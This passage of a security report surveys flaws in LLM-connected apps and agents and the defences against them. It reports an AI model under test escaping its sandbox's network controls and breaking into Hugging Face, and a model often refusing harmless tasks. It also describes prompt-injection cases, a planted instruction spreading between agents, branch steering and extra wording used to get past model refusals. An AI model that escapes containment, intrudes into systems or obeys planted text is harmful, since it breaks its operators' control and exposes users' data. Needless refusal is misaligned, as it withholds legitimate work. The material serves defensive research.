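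Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals broke into Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, twice in one month. In the first breach, they stole account details, billing information and secrets that give access to other systems. In the second, they reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider and gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data". That could include model weights, but Greig's account does not make clear whether it does. There is no indication that a framework's tool was involved in either breach.

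Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion in which an autonomous AI agent reached internal datasets and several service credentials. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) identifies the intruder as a model that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models, which matters because many people download them.

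The lack of known thefts may partly reflect what attackers want. A miner starts earning money at once, while stolen weights need a buyer or someone able to run them. But copying leaves the original in place, so a victim without records of outgoing traffic might never find out. The attackers had root access on many of the Ray clusters, which would have let them read any unencrypted weights stored on the same machines. A company that finds a miner on such a machine cannot conclude from the intact files that its model was not copied.

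## How such flaws are found, counted and repaired

People found many of the flaws in this report by reading source code or experimenting with a product. This is slow, and thousands of applications now pass a model's output to tools, so researchers have adapted two older methods that find flaws automatically. Static taint analysis examines a program's source code without running it. Fuzzing runs the program many times with different inputs and checks for misbehaviour.

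### Following a reply through the code

Static taint analysis marks any value that an attacker may influence as tainted, then follows it through the program. Whatever the program computes from a tainted value becomes tainted too. If a tainted value reaches a sink without an adequate check on the way, the analysis reports the path. Here is a version of the weather-diary tool:

```
reply = ask_model(question)
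text = reply["text"]
subprocess.run("grep " + text + " diary.txt", shell=True)
```

The analysis marks the reply as tainted because it came from a model. The taint passes to the search text and then to the command, which the last line passes to a shell. In a real application, these three lines may be in different files with dozens of functions between them.

Older analysers usually look for tainted values that arrive in a web request. *TaintP2X* (Junjie He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that starts from the model's reply instead. They gave it a list of 97 functions that return such a reply and 236 sinks. Developers often wrap these functions in their own code, so TaintP2X uses a language model to read the surrounding code and recognise the wrappers. It then follows the data forward from the replies and backward from the sinks, and looks for places where the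 two searches meet.

A path through the code may be harmless because the prompt is fixed text that no outsider can change, or because a check along the way makes the value safe. TaintP2X uses the language model to check for both possibilities and discards paths that look harmless. In the researchers' evaluation, these steps and the wrapper search together left 36 false alarms, compared with 168 when TaintP2X discarded nothing. Genuine findings also fell, from 95 to 78, although the researchers count only four as missed. Some of the remaining false alarms involved programs started from a list of arguments without a shell, a few of which may still be open to argument injection.

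The researchers ran TaintP2X on 4,772 GitHub repositories, each starred (bookmarked) by at least 50 users. The tool reported 101 paths in 75 repositories, and 74 of the paths led to code or command execution. One of the 101 paths was in gpt-engineer, a program that edits code for its user. The program checked that a file path began with its working folder before it determined where the path led, so the model could write files outside that folder.

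Most of the 101 paths remain unconfirmed as flaws. The researchers submitted 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven flaws and had fixed five by publication. The researchers did not report the other paths, mainly because someone had already published a warning, the harm was small or the code was only a test or demonstration.

### Prompting an agent until it reaches a sink

A traditional fuzzer makes small random changes to an input, such as flipping a few bits in an image file, and keeps the changes that make the program run new code. Neither step works well on an agent. Random changes to a sentence mostly produce nonsense, and *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that an agent can run the same code while doing completely different things, because its behaviour comes from the model.

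AgentFuzz changes the meaning of a prompt instead. Fengyu Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, describe how it works on each sink in an application:

1. It traces backwards through the source code from the sink and collects the names of the functions that lead there.
2. A language model guesses from these names what the tool does and writes a request for it. If a calculator leads to Python's eval function, the request might ask the agent to calculate 3 * (4 + 5).
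3. AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent, records which functions run and gives the prompt a score.
4. It picks the prompt with the best score and changes it. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request. If a condition in the code blocked the way, AgentFuzz calculates a value that meets the condition and puts it in the part of the prompt that supplied the argument.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a prompt reaches the sink or five minutes have passed. On reaching the sink, it inserts a harmless test value and checks whether the value arrives.

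The score in step 3 is:

F = 0.5S + 0.5/x − (0.2s + 0.1c)

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match those leading to the sink. The distance x is the number of steps through the code left between the agent and the sink. The last two terms lower the score according to how often AgentFuzz has already picked this prompt (s) and this chain of functions (c), so that it doesn't keep picking the same ones. For example, if S is 8, x is 2, s is 1 and c is 2, the score is 4 + 0.25 − 0.4 = 3.85.

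With these weights, meaning counts for far more than distance. The match in meaning can add 5 points, while distance adds at most 0.5 for a prompt that has not yet reached the sink. Distance often adds nothing, because agents tend to choose a tool by name at run time, and the analysis then cannot find a route to measure. The researchers tested each part of the score by switching it off. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws with the full score, 27 with distance but no judgement of meaning, and 26 when it picked prompts at random.

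Fengyu Liu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents with web interfaces, including AutoGPT and Langflow. The agents contained 828 sinks. The team found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, and these flaws received 23 CVE numbers. The tests took about three and a half hours of processor time per agent and cost at most $6.90 in model fees.

The researchers then confirmed by hand that an attacker could use each of the 34 flaws to do harm. In 14 cases they had to add wording to overcome a refusal or a developer's instruction, and in five they had to get around restrictions on the code. Every agent used GPT-4o, so some of these attacks might fail against a newer model, but the unsafe code would remain.

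To estimate what AgentFuzz had missed, the researchers examined 83 of the sinks that it had classed as safe. Users could not reach 78 of them, and four had adequate checks. The remaining one had a flaw. It was in an agent called Devika, which stored the attacker's text during one message and passed it to the sink only during the next. AgentFuzz looks for attacks that work with a single prompt, so it missed this one. *ChainFuzzer*, a fuzzer published in 2026, looks for related flaws that need several tools in sequence.

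The researchers say that AgentFuzz found 97% of the flaws, based on the one miss they knew of. They had examined only about a tenth of the sinks it passed as safe. If the rest contained flaws at the same rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten and found closer to 78%. Both estimates are weak because they rest on a single missed flaw.

### Where the two methods differ

Junjie He and colleagues compared the programs on 35 known flaws. TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith, the program behind the study of 51 applications, found 17, and AgentFuzz found seven. AgentFuzz's total understates its ability because it could run on only 12 of the 35 cases. It tests finished applications, and many of the flaws were in frameworks such as LangChain. On those 12 cases, TaintP2X found ten flaws and AgentFuzz found seven, including the two that TaintP2X missed.

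| | TaintP2X | AgentFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Python source code | Source code and a working copy of the application |
| Largest test | 4,772 repositories | 20 agents |
| Result | 101 possible paths, with seven flaws confirmed | 34 flaws, all demonstrated |
| What it tends to miss | Routes that a program settles only while running | Attacks that need more than one prompt |

A team with one application would benefit from using both static analysis and fuzzing. Static analysis can check all the code after every change, and fuzzing can then show which of the reported paths an attacker could exploit.

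### Old mistakes and a new route to them

Once someone has found and reported a flaw, it usually enters a public database. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They selected advisories that contained words such as "llm", "langchain" or "mcp". The most frequent types of weakness were familiar ones:

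| Weakness | CWE number | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | CWE-94 | 24 |
| Command injection, general | CWE-77 | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialization | CWE-502 | 22 |
| Command injection, operating system | CWE-78 | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (script that runs in a visitor's browser) | CWE-79 | 19 |
| Path traversal | CWE-22 | 18 |

CWE-78 is a narrower form of CWE-77, and one advisory can carry several CWE numbers, so adding the two rows might count some advisories twice. The keywords also caught 35 advisories, out of 295, for packages that had little to do with language models.

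The researchers drew 100 advisories at random from the remaining 260 and labelled them by hand with OWASP's 2025 categories. Thirty-seven advisories received more than one label. Supply Chain applied to 44 advisories, Excessive Agency to 20, Prompt Injection to 18 and Improper Output Handling to 12. The Supply Chain count is hard to interpret, since almost any flaw in a package is a supply-chain risk for the people who install it. The combinations of labels are more informative. Ten advisories had both Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency, which fits an attack that starts with text and succeeds because a tool has too much authority.

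Ma and colleagues asked whether each attack needed a language model. They collected 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source components from three databases. Five researchers reviewed them and kept the 116 that were related to language models. Attacks exploiting 41 of these needed a model, while the other 75 could be exploited without one. The collection is called LiLCVE.

Injection and code-execution weaknesses made up 65.9% of the 41 flaws, and 21 of the 41 (51.2%) were critical. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how far this critical share exceeds the share among other flaws. The components came from a list kept by Huntr, which pays people to report flaws in AI software, and this may draw attention to the most serious ones. With only 41 flaws, adding or removing four critical ratings would change the critical share by almost ten percentage points.

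Shifat and colleagues concluded that AI software had produced no new classes of weakness, whereas Ma and colleagues describe "a distinct vulnerability pattern". Both can be right, because a CWE number identifies the coding error, which is old, and Ma and colleagues traced a new route by which text reaches it. The text may start in a stranger's document, pass through a model that rewrites it, and arrive looking like the application's own output. Developers can therefore keep their existing lists of dangerous functions, but they also have to treat the model's reply as untrusted.

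Junjie He and colleagues point to a CWE type for flaws that take this route, CWE-1426, which covers improper validation of a generative model's output. It is not among the ten most frequent types in the GitHub advisories. If people who report flaws used it consistently, five researchers would not need to sort through 2,888 entries.

The share of "AI-specific" flaws also depends heavily on the definition. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 529 flaws in 77 projects and classified 98 (18.5%) as specific to language models. But 54 of those 98 involved poor handling of things such as model files, prompt templates and datasets, and Ma and colleagues would treat a malicious model file as an ordinary flaw. Only 24 of the 529 (4.5%) came from a failure to validate model output.

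### How common the flaws are

Databases record the flaws people have reported, but not how many working systems have them. Wang and colleagues also surveyed 63,243 AI services that anyone could reach over the internet, and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. A few popular projects, including Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services. The result therefore mostly reflects how quickly people update those projects, and is much weaker evidence about the hundreds of other frameworks.

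*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new flaws in MCP servers using a fuzzer of the same name. The fuzzer bases its tests on each tool's description. If a tool is described as reading files "within the workspace", ToFu requests a file outside the workspace and checks whether the tool returns it. An ordinary fuzzer would miss this kind of flaw because the tool doesn't crash. ToFu uses a language model to interpret the descriptions and suggest starting inputs, but fixed rules determine whether the tool has failed.

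In October 2026, the researchers reported 253 verified bugs in a test of 273 open-source servers with 3,405 tools. The bugs affected 118 servers (about 43%) and 343 tools (about 10%). The share of servers is much higher because a server counts as affected if any of its tools has a bug.

ToFu sends arguments directly to the tools, on the assumption that an attacker could have chosen them, so the count includes bugs that an attacker might find hard to reach through a real model. The bugs also range in seriousness from forged log entries to access to private files.

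These surveys give very different impressions of the risk:

| Source | What the researchers examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fengyu Liu and colleagues | 20 popular agents with web interfaces | A demonstrated attack | 70% |
| Wang and colleagues | 63,243 public services | A known flaw that is exploitable remotely | 45.6% |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 open-source MCP servers | A tool that breaks a rule implied by its description | 43% |
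| Junjie He and colleagues | 4,772 GitHub repositories | A possible path from a model's reply to a sink | 1.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 reported flaws | An attack that needs a model | 1.4% |

These shares cannot be combined into a single rate because the second column lists different kinds of things. One outdated version of Ollama may appear thousands of times in a survey of services, but Ollama's source code is a single repository. The last row gives one kind of flaw as a share of all reported flaws, so it does not measure how much software is affected. That share would have been 35% if Ma and colleagues had divided by the 116 flaws they kept. Adding up the flaws would count some of them twice. The SQL flaw in LlamaIndex, for example, is both in LiLCVE and among the 35 cases used to test TaintP2X.

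The results also depend on how thoroughly researchers search. AgentFuzz tested each of 20 agents for hours, and these were chosen partly because attackers would want to reach them. TaintP2X analyzed the code in thousands of repositories without running it. The gap between 70% and 1.6% probably reflects these choices more than differences in software quality. According to Ananto and colleagues, an earlier study found that even scanners made for MCP servers produce widely different results.

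### When AI agents write the repair

About a fifth of the GitHub advisories had no fix when Shifat and colleagues collected them. Ma and colleagues tested whether AI coding agents could repair the flaws in LiLCVE. They used 20 pairings of five agents with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). Two of the agents could work only on the Python projects.

Each pairing received a description of the flaw, with no hint of the official repair, and had one attempt to patch it. The patch had to pass security tests, which repeated the original attack and several variations, and functionality tests, which checked that the software still worked. The tests replayed harmful model output that the researchers had prepared, so the result did not depend on whether a live model produced it.

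On average, the pairings repaired 25.8% of the model-mediated flaws, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for the other flaws in LiLCVE. They did best on the three flaws in code that parses a model's reply or passes it on, repairing about 55% on average, compared with about 34% for the 20 flaws in which generated code or expressions reached an evaluator. They did worst on flaws in which an application displayed the model's output unsafely. 15 of the 20 pairings repaired none of these, though there were only four. The official patches for model-mediated flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared with 14 for the other flaws.

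The choice of model made a large difference. Averaged over the five agents, GPT-4o repaired about 10% of the model-mediated flaws and GPT-5.2-Codex about 36%. The best pairing, GPT-5.2-Codex with the OpenHands agent, repaired 22 of the 41 (54%), almost matching its 56% on the other flaws. This casts some doubt on the researchers' view that the extra difficulty does not depend on the model. Laboratories have released much stronger models since GPT-5.2-Codex came out in 2025, so the 25.8% is a poor guide to what coding agents can do now.

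Across all pairings, 469 failed attempts produced a patch, and 339 of those patches (72.3%) passed one set of tests but not the other. Of these, 219 kept the software working but failed to stop at least one attack, and 120 stopped the attacks but broke something users needed. The first kind of failure is more dangerous as well as more common, because users soon complain about a broken feature, while an attack that still works may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

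Ma and colleagues attribute both failures to the agents' tendency to filter the model's text instead of controlling the operation that received it. In LlamaIndex, an agent's keyword filter rejected harmless queries. The opposite failure occurred in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface that displayed HTML from the model without removing scripts (CVE-2024-3402). The coding agent added a check to the code that prepares ordinary messages, which stopped three variations of the attack. But messages that the program had already prepared skipped this code, so a fourth variation still worked. The developers' own repair cleaned every message at the point of display.

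Langflow's developers made a similar mistake when they protected a new endpoint and left the old ones open, so the problem is not limited to AI. It makes testing more important, because a developer who tried only the reported attack on ChuanhuChatGPT could easily have accepted the agent's patch. Successful repairs cost between $0.07 and about $10 each in model fees, and usually less than a dollar with the newer models, so a team can afford to request several patches. The team still needs tests to distinguish good patches from bad ones, including variations on the attack and harmless requests that resemble it.

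## Defences and what they cost

Suppose Priya's company adds another tool to its assistant, this time to search the project folders for a piece of text. A developer writes it in an afternoon:

```
def search_files(text, folder, options):
    command = "grep -r " + options + " " + text + " " + folder
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True)
```

The model supplies all three arguments. The tool runs on the application server, under the service account that can read all 300 folders. The server's environment variables hold the company's API keys, and the server can connect to any internet address. The tool is invented, but most of its faults resemble those in real products such as CAI.

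No single repair would make this tool safe, because each defence acts at a different point between the model's reply and the damage.

### What the model may ask for

The search text has to be a free string, since Priya might look for anything, but the other two arguments can be restricted. The folder can become a project identifier, which the tool looks up in a list, and the options can become a yes-or-no argument for ignoring case. The tool checks each value before it does anything else and refuses the call if any value is invalid. An attacker then cannot inject a command through the folder or the options. However, users who want another of grep's features have to wait for the developer to add it.

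The search text is still dangerous if it goes through a shell, so the tool should start grep from a list:

```
subprocess.run(["grep", "-r", "-F", "--", text, path],
               capture_output=True, timeout=10)
```

The two hyphens stop grep from treating the text as an option, and -F makes it search for the exact text instead of a pattern. This takes almost no extra work for a single program. A tool that feeds one program's output into another needs more code. The list also does not protect against flaws in the program itself.

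Some tools cannot reduce their input to identifiers because they take search filters or web addresses, which vary too much. An allowlist is the best choice for these tools, as in Semantic Kernel's repaired filter, but someone has to keep the list up to date.

Withholding a tool from the model is often less work than securing it, and it was enough to stop the attack on Semantic Kernel's download helper. The company could give the model only search and read functions when Priya asks a question about a document, and add others when she starts a different task. The application should choose the tools based on her request, before the model reads any documents, because otherwise a hostile document could influence the choice. Withholding some tools does not fix flaws in the ones that remain.

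### Keys that the agent never sees

A delegated token limits the search to folders Priya can read, and a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use the token. The company's API keys need a different solution because they belong to the application, not to any user.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a defence from a healthcare technology company that ran nine agents in production. An audit had found 12 API keys in one agent's shell settings. The company's design moves the keys to a proxy, a program that runs in its own container next to the agent. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key. The proxy checks the request's destination and size, adds the key and forwards the request.

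An attacker who takes over the agent cannot copy the keys but can still send requests through the proxy until someone notices. Limiting the rate and destination of these requests reduces the harm. The company also has another service to maintain, and an attacker who breaks into the proxy gets every key it holds.

### Containers and virtual machines

If an attacker runs code despite these measures, a sandbox limits what the code can reach. Sandboxes differ mainly in how they separate the code from the host's kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and the network.

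A container has its own view of files, processes and network connections but uses the host's kernel, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that kernel may be able to break out. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an attacker also has to escape the program that simulates the machine. Firecracker, which Amazon uses in its cloud, runs virtual machines stripped down to start quickly, called microVMs. Google's gVisor is a compromise that places a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the host.

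Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, ran the same data-analysis job in five products and counted the kinds of request each made to the host's kernel. The container product made 62, gVisor 41 and the Firecracker product 13. A product that makes fewer kinds of request exposes less of the kernel to attack, but the count does not measure whether the exposed part has flaws.

*Nanvix* (2026) uses a small web program to compare the speed of several systems. The cold start includes setting up the sandbox and its network and answering the first request. The figures are medians.

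| Where the program runs | Cold start | Later requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process, no sandbox | 3 ms | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker, started from nothing | 1,055 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Firecracker, started from a saved snapshot | 69 ms | Not reported |

gVisor starts much faster than a fresh microVM but takes longer to answer each later request. Docker containers were not part of this test. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, put Docker's start at about 300 ms. They also give only about 100 ms for Firecracker, so these figures depend heavily on what the clock includes.

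Wang and Zheng's own product, Sandlock, uses Linux features to block any file, network address or operation that the developer has not allowed. It needs no separate kernel or container image. In their tests, it added about 5 ms to a program's start-up time and did not measurably slow a Redis database, which ran at only about 76% of its normal speed in Docker. But Sandlock relies on the host's kernel being secure, and its developers recommend a microVM when hostile customers share a machine.

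Even a microVM would add a barely noticeable delay to Priya's search. Maiti reports that the model's replies took 500 to 3,000 ms, so a 69 ms start would add 2 to 14% to the time for one reply. gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new connection in that company's agents and made reading files 20 to 40% slower.

Sandboxing slows a coding agent more, because the agent may start dozens of programs a minute. *ParaCell* (2026) attributes about 40% of an agent task's time to its tools, so a sandbox that made every tool take 25% longer would lengthen the whole task by about 10%. Keeping one sandbox open for the session avoids repeated starts, but a file planted by one command is still there when the next one runs. Some build tools also depend on details of Linux that gVisor does not reproduce exactly.

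A sandbox needs updates like any other software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of the underlying engines usually had a fix ready when a flaw became public, but that some products took more than a year to adopt a new version. The self-hosted version of E2B had used the same release of Firecracker for 399 days. An operator therefore has to check a product's updates as well as its type of sandbox.

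### Running code in the user's browser

An application can run generated code in the user's browser instead of on its own server. Two of the applications that Liu and colleagues failed to attack did this. The code then cannot read the server's keys or other customers' files, and the browser blocks its access to most of the user's own files.

The user's session needs separate protection. If the code runs as part of the application's page, it may read the conversation or send requests as the user, like the script in DeepSeek's chat interface. The developer can prevent this by running the code under a different web origin. The server also has to treat any result as untrusted, because the user controls the browser that produced it.

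Running code in the user's browser suits small calculations and charts. A large dataset may not fit in the browser's memory, some Python packages do not work there, and the application has to send the user whatever data the code needs. Browsers usually run such code as WebAssembly, a compact format for programs in a restricted environment. In *Kirin* (2026), a server started about 720 WebAssembly services in a minute, compared with 180 Docker containers, but a user's laptop may perform very differently.

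### How a sandbox loses its value

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes between protecting the host from the sandbox and protecting the data inside the sandbox. A virtual machine is good at keeping code away from files outside it. But people usually want an agent to work on their files, so they mount a folder in the sandbox, and hostile code can then read everything in that folder. If they mount their entire home folder, this may include SSH keys and saved logins.

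An attacker's code can also escape the sandbox through a writable folder by changing a project's build script, which the developer may later run on the host. Mounting the folder as read-only prevents this, but a coding agent has to write files. Sandlock can hold the agent's changes separately until someone accepts or discards them, which helps if that person reads the changes before deciding.

Credentials inside a sandbox also weaken it. An attacker who obtains a cloud key can use it without escaping the sandbox, if the network allows it. Functions that run on the host on behalf of the sandbox, such as Semantic Kernel's file helpers, are also part of its boundary, so they need the same checks as any other tool.

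A capable agent may also escape its sandbox on its own. Prasakis notes that before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, it got past its sandbox's network controls by exploiting a chain of flaws.

In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents through personal and university contacts, so the figure is only a rough indication. Users complained about setting up the sandbox and sharing files with it. Mounting more folders would make sharing easier but remove much of the protection.

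### Limits on the network

Code that steals a file still has to send it somewhere. The search tool doesn't need an internet connection, so the operator can block all its outgoing traffic without losing any functionality.

Other tools need some connections. Maiti's company gave each type of agent a list of permitted services. Its research agents, for example, could reach only Anthropic, GitHub and the project-management service Linear. These services sometimes change their network addresses, so someone has to update the rules or install software that follows the changes. Developers also need exceptions when they try a new service.

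Attackers could still steal data through a permitted service. For example, a rule that allows GitHub would not stop an agent from uploading files to an attacker's GitHub account. Sandlock can also restrict which pages and types of request a program may use. For encrypted traffic, however, this requires the program to trust a certificate that lets Sandlock read its messages, which makes Sandlock a more attractive target.

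Sandlock resolves each permitted domain once, at the start, and keeps that address, which prevents DNS rebinding. Checking each message adds about 0.035 ms, which is trivial compared with the time a model takes to reply.

### What to watch on the host

Logs can help defenders stop an attack sooner, though they don't prevent it. Microsoft recommends monitoring what an agent's process does on its machine, because an attacker can disguise the purpose of a prompt more easily than that of a running program. If an agent suddenly opens a command line or saves a script in a startup folder, that is worth investigating even if the conversation looked harmless.

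Microsoft published queries that look for such events over the previous 30 days. One looks for agents with "semantic kernel" in their file path or starting command, so it could miss an application under another name. It would also raise many false alarms for a coding agent, which routinely opens command lines. The search tool is much easier to monitor, since it should never start any program except grep.

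Logs are also useful after an update. Microsoft advises operators to work out when the vulnerable version was running, search the logs from that period for suspicious activity and, if they find any, replace any credentials the agent could reach. This works only if the operator kept the logs where an attacker on the machine could not delete them.

The operating system can block some actions as well as record them. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system for enforcing rules on agents in this way. With 32 rules, it slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and a large software build by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%.

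### CaMeL: a plan that hostile text cannot change

The measures described so far limit the damage from a bad tool call. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits which calls hostile text can trigger, even if the text misleads a model.

CaMeL uses two models. The first sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no documents or web pages. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting. In simplified form, the plan is:

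```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_second_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan. It stores the channel's messages in a variable without showing them to the first model. The second model, which has no tools, reads them and returns an address. If a stranger has posted an instruction to email the company's files elsewhere, the instruction may mislead the second model, but the plan contains no step that emails those files.

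The stranger can still post a false address for Bob, so CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels before each tool call. A policy could block messages to an address taken from a public channel. But the user asked to send a message to such an address, so the policy would block the legitimate request along with the attack unless the application let the user confirm the address.

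*SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of data label. Confidentiality labels keep private data from people who should not have it, and integrity labels keep untrusted data from influencing important actions. Where developers write a separate policy for each tool, the protection is only as good as those policies.

CaMeL also does not repair unsafe tools, so developers who use it still need to start programs safely. If send_message pasted the address into a shell command, a malicious address could still inject a command unless a policy stopped untrusted values from reaching that tool.

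### Test results for CaMeL and its successors

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the CaMeL defence stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. Agents using it completed about as many tasks as they did without it. Later tests in more complicated settings showed greater drawbacks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others. It found that a planted instruction could pass from one agent to another even when each used CaMeL. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, which contained a planted instruction, and a second agent received the summary as part of its own instructions. The second agent treated the planted text as coming from its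 user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, so the planted text never reaches the receiving agent's planner. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attempts for each figure.

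| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Success rates fell partly because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. The tests used no policies on data, so the success rate might fall further in a real system with strict policies.

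The drawbacks are greater still for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because the planner has to prepare for every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote plans with many alternative branches and about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in AgentDojo. The strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance, although some small models improved.

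CaMeL prevents an attacker from adding steps to the plan, but not from choosing which of the planned branches the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this attack, which they call branch steering, by placing a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent followed its branch for closing such notices and clicked on the fake one.

Other designs try to recover some of the lost function. Fides, another system that labels data, plans one action at a time while hiding tool results from the planner. An agent that has read something untrusted may be unable to do anything useful afterwards, so *APPA* (2026) gives it approved ways to continue when a policy blocks an action. In APPA's tests, agents kept between 64.2% and 91% of their usefulness, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

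CaMeLoT checks a plan before any tool runs, so that an agent does not spend an hour on a task whose last step is forbidden. It can reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the burden of such controls also depends on the number of agents, the connections between them and which agents have sensitive tools. Administrators can change all of these, so they may be able to reduce the burden without weakening the policy.

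### Filters and training

A company can instead rely on filters and model training, which are easy to add to an existing application and let the agent change its plan as it receives new information.

They also work better than they used to. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL there would have made it less useful without improving its score. A company whose agent reads documents but cannot send, change or run anything could reasonably rely on a strong model and a filter.

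But the attackers in that test used fixed prompts, whereas a real attacker can keep trying new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model tested. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, an attacker who sends 100,000 emails can expect about ten successes. Training can also make a model too cautious. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in the benchmark, perhaps because they resembled a security test.

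CaMeL's separation protects against the attacks it was designed for, however persuasive the hostile text is, provided that the interpreter is correct, the policies are suitable and the tools are safe. For an agent that can move money or publish code, this protection seems worth having even though the agent completes fewer tasks. Filters and training are still useful because they also reduce branch steering and false answers, which CaMeL leaves possible.

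### When to ask a person

A person can notice things that no policy covers. Priya may know that a supplier never needs salary data, or that her manager would not ask for a payment by email. Her approval is most useful before an action that is rare, serious and hard to reverse, such as sending a file outside the company or deleting a project.

User approval is much less valuable when it is required before every command. A coding agent that starts dozens of programs a minute would leave its user only a second or two to judge each one. *APPA* warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to the requests. A user who has approved 200 harmless searches is unlikely to study the next request carefully, and will probably choose "always allow" if that option is available.

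The company can interrupt users less often by letting harmless actions run in a sandbox without approval. When approval is needed, the application should show the actual recipient, file name or amount rather than the model's description, which an attacker may have influenced. The approval should cover only those values, so that the agent cannot change the recipient afterwards. For the most serious actions, the company can seek approval from someone other than the person who started the task.

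Software can ensure that a person is asked to approve an action, but it cannot ensure that they think before answering. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps a security team and may disconnect a suspicious computer from the network. Their policy requires the incident team's approval first, and CaMeLoT rejects any plan that leaves out this step.

### Who has to act

Library maintainers set the defaults that application developers start with. They can make the safe way to start a program the easiest, keep internal helpers out of the model's list of tools, and require a login. One such change protects thousands of applications, which is the best argument for safer defaults in the MCP libraries. But the maintainers do not know what Priya's company needs to search or who may read its files.

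The application's developer has to choose the tools, define their arguments and pass on the user's identity. An operator usually cannot fix problems with these from outside the application, but does control the machine, including its accounts, sandbox, network rules, logs and updates. An operator that runs its own models also decides whether to accept only file formats that cannot carry code.

These roles often fall to the same few people in a small company, but it still helps to assign each change to someone. For the search tool, the work might be divided like this:

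| Part of the tool | Before | After | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Three free strings | Search text, a project identifier and a yes-or-no choice | Developer |
| Starting grep | One string for a shell | A list, with a separator before the text | Developer, with help from the library's defaults |
| Other tools on offer | Everything the assistant has | Reading files, and sending email with approval | Developer |
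| Access to files | Service account, 300 folders | Priya's token for one project, valid for ten minutes | Developer and operator |
| Isolation | None | A microVM with one read-only folder and no keys | Operator |
| Network | Any address | None | Operator |
| Logs | None | Each search and its user, with an alert if anything except grep starts | Operator |

The application uses Priya's token outside the microVM to fetch the project's files, so the token never enters the sandbox. The fetching code now needs its own careful checks, because it takes a project identifier from the model and has access that the sandbox lacks.

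If the supplier's document again contains instructions to find the salary files and send them away, the model can search for "salary" only in the project Priya has open. The search text cannot start another program, and grep has no connection for sending the results. If the model tries to email them instead, Priya sees the outside address and the attached text before anything is sent. The document can still make the model give her a false summary, which none of the changes in the table would prevent.
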